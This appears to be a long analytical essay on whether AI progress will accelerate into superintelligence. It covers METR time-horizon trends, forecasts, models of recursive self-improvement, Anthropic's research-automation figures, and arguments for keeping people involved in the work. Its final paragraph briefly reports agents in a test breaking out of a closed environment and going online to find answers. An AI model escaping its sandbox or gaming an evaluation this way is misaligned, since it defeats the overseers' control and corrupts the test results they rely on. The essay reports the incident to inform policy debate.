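METR agrees with its critics that its tasks are cleaner than most work. A real job usually depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and other people's opinions, and no program can score the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results look substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

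Naam estimates the gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. By his estimate, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

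Even a large gap may cause only a short delay if AI performance on real work improves as fast as it does on the benchmark. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at 89 days each. Naam's more important claim is that performance on real work doesn't improve that fast, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* complicate this. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and fitting METR's curve to each month's two figures gives the following horizons.

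| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This estimate is rough because it uses only two points per month and most of the results lie outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved. But the estimate suggests why the two sides disagree. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to what forecasters expect, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Progress has therefore been rapid for people who can check an agent's work and try again, but very slight for those who need the work to be right without checking.

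METR has tried to cover messier work in its newest measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

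Choosing what to measure is a large part of AI research, so models' failure to design useful evaluations matters to anyone who expects AI to take over that research soon. But a score of zero is little help in predicting how fast scores will rise, as ARC-AGI-3 showed within six months. Doubters would have a stronger case if models still designed no useful evaluations after another year of progress on checkable tasks.

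METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas outside software development, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, where the data are less reliable. It found similar exponential trends in time horizons but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI that can do month-long programming tasks might manage only minutes-long tasks in some other job.

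### Why longer tasks do not amount to superintelligence

Even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend would not reach ASI, because METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes, or is estimated to take, to do it. A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a year. That would be very valuable, but it would not put the model far beyond the best humans. Even an infinite horizon would only mean that the model could do whatever people can.

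METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and a company can run many copies at once. Forecasters therefore argue that a laboratory with such a model could get decades of programming done in a month. But doing a large amount of work in some fields isn't enough to count as superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

So the forecast depends on AI research turning this extra labour into much better AI. Cotra said in November that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She meant evidence about the feedback loop in AI research, because no trend in task length could imply that by itself. Doubters are right that the time horizon alone is not enough to forecast ASI. But measurements of it do give forecasters a reason to expect AI systems that do long stretches of skilled work, and there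 are no comparable measurements for Newport's Tyrannosaurus.

### How far forecasts differ, and how earlier ones turned out

Forecasters who look at the same trends give dates decades apart, partly because they are predicting different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, compares his own view with the AI Futures Project's latest update. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The dates below from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, come from its list of questions in July.

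| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Probably in 2027, by Mowshowitz's account |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | Less than 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
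| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median chance that AGI will exist before 2100 was 80 percent, so their answers imply a chance of very roughly 40 percent by 2050. None of these questions is about ASI, though AI that met the institute's definition would be close to it. The surveys and the Metaculus figures also predate METR's report on Anthropic, which led many people to move their forecasts earlier.

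Some recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in the spring. Cotra had started from the long-run doubling time and raised her estimate only a little for faster recent growth. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

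Others expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours on the tasks it then used, and the first model above eight hours came six months later. A year later, Greenblatt's forecast was too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic.

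The forecasts of task length were off by months, some too early and some too late. That is a respectable record for predictions about a new technology, and it is evidence against dismissing the trends as hype. But these forecasts looked ahead by a year at most and concerned tests that already existed, so they give us little evidence about whether the same people can predict when AI will take over research, or what will happen after that.

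## Whether AI can speed up its own development

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines than people can would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If a machine is twice as good at design but its next problem is three times as hard, progress slows. Forecasters who predict an explosion therefore have to show that AI's ability to do AI research will grow faster than the difficulty of that research.

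### Why the return to research matters so much

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden develop a modern version of Good's argument in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI has automated AI research and that computing power stays fixed, so only software can improve. Forethought defines software as anything that gets more out of the same chips, including training methods, artificial training data and ways to let a finished model reason for longer.

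The simplest form of the model has two parts. Software quality A depends on R, the total research effort so far,

A = R^r,

and new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A, since better software gets more and better AI researchers out of the same chips. The exponent r is the return to research. A 1 percent increase in total effort improves software by about r percent.

To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much new effort as the one before. The AI researchers supply twice as much effort per month after each doubling, so the next one takes less time. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much new effort, and progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

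| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Nobody expects that, because software must eventually reach some limit, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far away the limit is. If software could improve a trillionfold, as Forethought roughly guesses, the first thousandfold improvement would take 6.3 years and the remaining billionfold improvement would take less than three. The speed-up would seem modest in the early years.

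The starting pace matters too, because a low r rules out a lasting explosion but still allows a large burst of progress. If automating research cut the first doubling to three months, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. Even with r at 0.7, software would then double three times in about a year before the slowdown became obvious.

### Whether research has to wait for chips and people

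AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips, so even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have to wait for the results. The simple model leaves out this limit because it treats thinking as the only research input that grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

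To include this, suppose that new effort arrives at a rate proportional to

A^s × E^(1 − s),

where E is the computing power for experiments and s is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. If E stays fixed, progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and s at 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months, so the explosion disappears.

Economists usually estimate a weight like s from spending, on the assumption that companies divide their budgets sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If s is one third, r has to be greater than 3. The true requirement could be easier or harder to meet, depending on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but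 their results were inconclusive.

Forecasters can reply that better software makes experiments cheaper as well. If a training run needs half as much computing, the same chips can do twice as many runs. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that some improvements pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

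C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

The supply of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed. Forethought describes two slower feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. AI companies can spend their revenue on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. But factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

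In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents were writing AI software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. He quotes a 2010 essay in which Naam offered Intel as an example of a self-improving superintelligence. Intel used its faster chips in the computers on which it designed the next ones, yet its growth slowed. Naam's example shows that a feedback loop can exist without causing runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because Intel still relied on human engineers for much of the work.

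Vinding concludes that whether intelligence can grow explosively is basically the same question as whether the economy can. That is too strong as an argument against ASI, because an AI could surpass people in every intellectual field while factories and power stations grew at their usual pace, if existing chips were enough to run it.

People can be a bottleneck for as long as they do part of the work. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

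1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster, a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding is half of AI research and becomes ten times faster, research becomes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that people's reviews of code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code, if it trusted AI to do so.

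### How uncertain the estimates of r are

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both and put the growth of effort at about threefold a year, based on two- to threefold growth in staff at the leading laboratories and about 3.3-fold growth in chips. Estimates of software progress vary much more. The values of r below are calculated from their figures.

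| Estimate of software progress | Yearly improvement | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Basic training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Basic training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

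These numbers are compatible with both a fizzle and an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, the dividing line between the two in Forethought's simple model. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their work and an earlier Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

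The underlying data are poor. Outsiders don't know how much computing went into most models released since 2024, so they can't easily separate better software from more computing. Company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on running AI agents for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But running agents is an input to research, and if software progress grew by much less than research effort, r is lower than the older data suggest.

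Even a good estimate of past returns might not hold for AI researchers. Progress so far has come from people who could choose any line of research, while AI may be good at only some of them. Suppose that training needs two processes, each of which uses half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing to a tenth would reduce the total by 45 percent, and eliminating it would reduce the total by only 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one component and then stalls on another. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

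Forecasters can take some reassurance from past progress, because researchers have kept finding new kinds of improvement when old ones ran out. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2's prediction of text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, laboratories were rapidly hiring people and buying chips throughout that period, so the steady progress does not prove that a fixed stock of chips would be enough to sustain it.

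### Why frozen parameters do not stop the loop

An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use notes from yesterday's work, but it doesn't become a better researcher overnight as Good's machine might. Cegłowski saw the need to retrain as a reason to doubt that AI could improve itself at all.

The objection is correct about a single model, but the feedback loop runs from one generation of models to the next. One model helps write the training code, generate the data and choose the experiments for its successor, which then does the same work better. Engineers also improve finished models without retraining them, as OpenAI did when it nearly tripled its model's ARC-AGI-3 score by managing the model's memory better.

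Retraining slows the loop of self-improvement. If a new model takes four months to train and test, it can't help build the next one until those four months are over, however fast it runs. Better software can shorten training, but a laboratory may instead use the speedup to train a stronger model in the same time. These delays make an intelligence explosion over a weekend implausible for today's LLMs, but they don't rule out one that takes a few years.

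### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (AI is not involved) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic classified its work using internal records such as Slack messages and found that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

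Who does the work is changing rapidly, but the index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller if access to chips was limiting the work. Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, but this too is more a measure of effort than of results.

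Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the company's figures. More code can mean more useful work, but an AI may also write 300 lines where a person would have written 40.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test of research skill in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a question or find a method, because the published paper already supplies both.

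Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's choices beat the humans' 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This is better evidence about judgement, though choosing well at a given point in a project is easier than deciding which project to start. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems, where a program can measure the result, than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

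OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion, since agents working alone still failed to complete about two thirds of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Such agents can do a great deal of work for a laboratory, but people still have to run the research.

Staff surveys produce the largest estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, METR warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, as its earlier experiment with programmers had shown. But it also criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

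### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Their test allows for partial automation, unlike Forethought's simple model. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that each doubling of software quality is worth about 4.5 points. Progress then accelerates by itself if

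r × u × 6.5 > 1,

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point, and 6.5 is those 4.5 points divided by ln 2. With r equal to 1, u has to exceed about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as the Anthropic survey suggests, it rose about 9 percent per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

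The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the inputs. A loop strength above 1 means that progress accelerates by itself.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The only combination that passes is the most generous one, which pairs the survey's fourfold gain with the estimate that software improves tenfold a year. That estimate doesn't fit the index well. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, tenfold better software would add 15 points a year and the usual four- to fivefold growth in computing would add 9 or 10, for a total of 24 or 25. The best score has recently risen by only 14 to 16 points a year. A threefold yearly improvement in software fits much better, since the model then predicts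 a rise of 16 to 18 points.

If r equals 1, the loop would have to be 1.8 times stronger based on the fourfold figure, or 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger based on the METR survey's figures. The upper part of that range overlaps with Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is also closer to the lower survey figures than to a fourfold gain.

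But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose research productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first 12 points, then to four times that starting level over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have added more than 25 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains have been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is therefore good evidence that an explosion had not begun by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

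A one-time jump in speed could also look like the start of an explosion. In Forethought's simple model with r at 0.7, a jump that halves the first doubling time from 12 months to 6 leads to later doublings of 8, 11 and 15 months, so the gain in speed is gone after three doublings. With r at 1.2, the doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. An observer would probably need two or three years of good data to tell these cases apart. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. CSET also found that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', reported in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over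 25% of its research and development*, would help.

Expert forecasts are also inconclusive. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, because an AI could build its successor without help and the returns could still be too low for progress to accelerate.

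### From faster AI research to superintelligence

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a thousandfold improvement in software would add about 45 points on the Epoch index. GPT-6 Astra is 41 points above GPT-4, so the gain would be slightly larger than all the progress between those two models. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for ASI. The relationship between computing and points may also be different far outside the range in which Epoch AI measured it.

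For the feedback loop to work, AI only has to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might then advance extremely quickly in programming, mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, but slowly in fields where good data are scarce or results take months to arrive. Such a system would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

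The narrow gains could still spread to other kinds of work. An AI that was superhuman at improving algorithms might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, or how to update its own parameters while working. That would remove much of the data shortage that holds AI back elsewhere and answer the objection about frozen models. A doubter can accept that AI research may accelerate and still reasonably ask for evidence that AI is close to such a discovery. The surveys, code counts and automation figures from 2026 don't provide that evidence.

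## Why these practitioners put human-AI interaction first

People who build tools on today's models have to choose what to work on before they know whether AI research will accelerate. Howard and others who prefer to work on human-AI interaction give four reasons, none of which requires ASI to be impossible. Each reason could be right even if the others were wrong.

### People have to catch the mistakes

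Howard thinks it makes no difference whether an LLM understands a task or only pretends to, as long as the pretence works, but it is hard to know when it has stopped working. *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* gives an example from his own company, whose product depends on IPyKernel, over 5,000 lines of code that run Python in interactive notebooks. A new version kept crashing, and Howard couldn't see why. He switched between two OpenAI models for a couple of weeks and got a version that worked, which as far as he can tell nobody else has. But no one, including him, understands the code, so he can't say whether it leaks memory or will break next year, and he doesn't know whether to rely on it for his product.

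Narayanan's team at Princeton has tried to measure this kind of problem. In his July keynote for AI as Normal Technology, he explained that an agent with 70 percent accuracy might solve the same 70 percent of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30 percent of attempts at any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. Both agents would usually get the same benchmark score. His team tested models released over about two years for consistency, for robustness to small changes, for whether they could tell when they had failed, and for how much damage their failures did. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated, and trusted with high stakes, but not all three.

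How long people should keep checking an agent's results as models improve depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a result takes six minutes and catches 90 percent of mistakes, and that each missed mistake wastes five hours. Checking then saves time if the agent gets more than about 2.2 percent of its results wrong. If a missed mistake wastes 500 hours, checking saves time down to about one error in 4,500 results. Better models therefore weaken this reason for working on human-AI interaction, but much sooner for drafting emails than for running a hospital.

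### People who stop doing the work stop understanding it

Howard tells his staff that almost the only thing he cares about is how fast their own abilities grow. He likes the computer scientist John Ousterhout's saying, "a little bit of slope makes up for a lot of intercept". If one programmer relies on AI and produces 30 percent more today but learns nothing, a colleague whose output grows each year by 10 percent of today's level will catch up in three years.

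Howard believes that learning has to be hard work. He studied Chinese for ten years with software that showed him each flashcard just before he would have forgotten it. It was exhausting, but more than 15 years later he still remembers his Chinese. Coding agents remove much of that effort. He thinks the agents help complete beginners, who can now build small apps, and veterans who can judge code at a glance. He worries about everyone with 2 to 20 years of experience. Of the risks from current AI, "people enfeebling themselves" concerns him most.

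Rachel Thomas, who co-founded fast.ai with Howard, explains in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026) why skipping the work also harms the result. She refers to the mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. When a chatbot goes straight from request to answer, the user misses the thinking needed to judge the answer or to solve the next problem that builds on it.

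Howard supports automating some work, because he thinks experts gain when a machine takes over a part of the job that it can do well by itself. In about 2014 he founded Enlitic, a medical AI company whose software found possible nodules in lung scans so that radiologists could concentrate on deciding whether a nodule was malignant. He says he doesn't know which parts of programming are suitable for this, since he isn't sure he could have become an expert without typing a lot of code.

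Howard's argument about slope also assumes that human skill will keep its value. If AI overtook every programmer within three years, the colleague who kept learning would catch up just as their skill lost its value. Thomas has another reason, which would hold even then. She considers reading, writing and understanding texts "core parts of being human".

### Superintelligence takes attention and money from tools that help now

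In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a malicious or careless person with an AI's help would probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They also asked why anyone should trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we won't deal with the harm present systems cause. Thomas complains that AI ethics often dwells on theoretical questions instead of actual suffering. She also describes AI that is presented as useful in schools, including a product on which the Los Angeles school district wasted $3 million before prosecutors charged its founder with fraud.

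That is mostly a complaint about attention. The complaint about money is harder to support, because none of these writers estimates how much useful work the pursuit of ASI displaces. Some of the spending has also helped them. Companies trying to build AGI made the language models that now type about 90 percent of Howard's code. He says this hasn't made him much more productive, since typing was never the slow part, but their models also fixed his notebook software.

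The trade-off is clearest for computing power, because a chip running self-improvement experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Wang wrote in November 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power for "serving people and customers" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

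### Powerful AI in a few hands is dangerous

Howard's political argument is the one he has worked out in most detail. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to proposals that governments license the development of the most capable models. He reasoned as follows:

- A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
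- A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service.
- The few companies with the full model can use it to build better ones, so their lead grows.
- Everyone who wants power then tries to steal the model or take over an organisation that has it.

Howard then considered licensing in two possible futures. If AI's abilities hit a limit, licensing is unnecessary and helps a few companies dominate a valuable market. If they don't, licensing creates an imbalance of power that could destroy society. Licensing does harm either way, so Howard doesn't need to know which future is coming and sets aside the question of how powerful AI will become. "We're all just guessing", he said in March. In 2023 he saw no reason to think AI was near its limits, so he wasn't assuming that progress would stop.

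He would rather regulate risky uses of AI and give everyone access to the models. Defenders would then have the same tools as attackers, and he believes most people would use them to create and protect. He compares this to the spread of writing, printing and the vote, which people in power also resisted. Access alone isn't enough if people can't direct and check what the models do, so the political argument leads to work on human-AI interaction.

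In June 2026 Howard applied the same idea to self-improvement in the thread that Willison (2026) reposted. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, but he suggested that anyone who does should stop the laboratory with the best model from using it to develop frontier AI, and let everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. He was wrong to claim that under this rule the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition", because the second-best laboratory could use the best model to build a better one. That laboratory would then lose the right to use its own model for frontier development, and the former leader could overtake it in turn. The rule would do more to stop one laboratory from pulling far ahead than to slow AI progress.

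### Whether the case depends on doubting superintelligence

Thomas's story suggests that it doesn't. She left the field in 2023, burnt out from pushing back against much richer companies, and did a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In August 2026 she announced that she had joined Howard at Answer.AI. Her friends hate AI, and she agrees with many of their complaints: people are outsourcing their thinking, executives exaggerate, and a few billionaires hold more power than ever. She came back because she thinks the technology is useful anyway and wants to work on a version that protects human judgement. Answer.AI's product, Solveit, is designed on the assumption that the AI can make mistakes, and it lets people edit the AI's replies. Thomas gives all four reasons in some form and never mentions superintelligence.

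Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, reaches a similar conclusion although he agrees that AGI could arrive within five years, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025). He described superintelligence as a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts beyond human oversight, and called it an "anti-goal". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that nobody he has met can explain how to contain such a system. He would rather build separate systems for fields such as medicine and energy, with limits on their autonomy. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft is willing to give up some capability for this approach. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers ability but not autonomy, so the systems Suleyman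 wants could still be close to ASI.

Wang goes further, since he thinks superintelligence "is arriving". In the Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he points to a mathematician who had just announced that he used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Wang considers AI research much less demanding than that proof, and says AI now lacks only know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. Yet he rejects any "handover" of society to AI and wants people to have "greater agency and empowerment", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that Wang offered no concrete alternative and didn't say Meta would slow down.

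Both executives argue for keeping people in control, which is not quite Howard's case for keeping them involved in the work. Suleyman says Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors solved at most about 20 percent. A hospital could control such a system by limiting what it may do and still leave its doctors with little to contribute to a diagnosis.

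Doubting superintelligence isn't enough to justify the conclusion either. An insurer can consider ASI a fantasy and still want software to settle every routine claim without a person. Dettmers dismisses ASI but wants agents to write most code. Narayanan hopes that agents will become more reliable and automation easier. Doubt does strengthen some of the four reasons. If AI is unlikely to surpass people soon, people's skills will keep their value for longer, and companies that let those skills wither are making a worse bet.

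### What it would cost to be wrong

The forecasters' main objection is that even a small chance of ASI may matter more than everything else on the list. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. They agreed that either figure is high enough that a plan is needed.

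Suppose that ASI arrives with probability p, that an unprepared society then loses L, and that preparation would remove a share r of the loss at a cost c. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c.

The table uses invented values of 1 for c and 1,000 for L. It includes a 1 percent row because Howard in 2023 cited an estimate of less than 1 percent for transformative AGI by 2043. Any number above 1 means the policy is worth its cost.

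| Chance of ASI | Removes 5% of the loss | Removes 0.1% of the loss | Makes the loss 2% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.1 | −2 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.5 | −10 |

If preparation removes 5 percent of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both prepare. If it removes only 0.1 percent, neither should. A plan's effectiveness can therefore matter more than the probability people usually argue about.

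Some doubters reply that the probability is tiny. Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI belongs in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, which nobody plans for. If we could never dismiss a risk for being too unlikely, a forecaster could justify any expense by imagining a large enough disaster. But a doubter who makes this argument has to defend a probability well below Erdil's, which is difficult after the progress of 2026.

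Howard's reply is better because it doesn't depend on how likely ASI is. He in effect claims that licensing belongs in the last column, with the policies that a higher chance of ASI only makes worse. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming, also sees the people who control AI as the danger.

This answers proposals to concentrate AI in a few hands, but it has little bearing on an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. Giving more people access to such a system wouldn't make it obedient. Howard argued in 2023 that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do nothing until someone uses them. Three years later, agents taking a test broke out of a closed environment and went online to look for answers, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that Mounk and Kaplan discussed. Running a test is a kind of use, but rules that covered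 only finished products would not have applied to it. Howard's preference for open access also depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers, which may not be possible for biological weapons even if it is for software.

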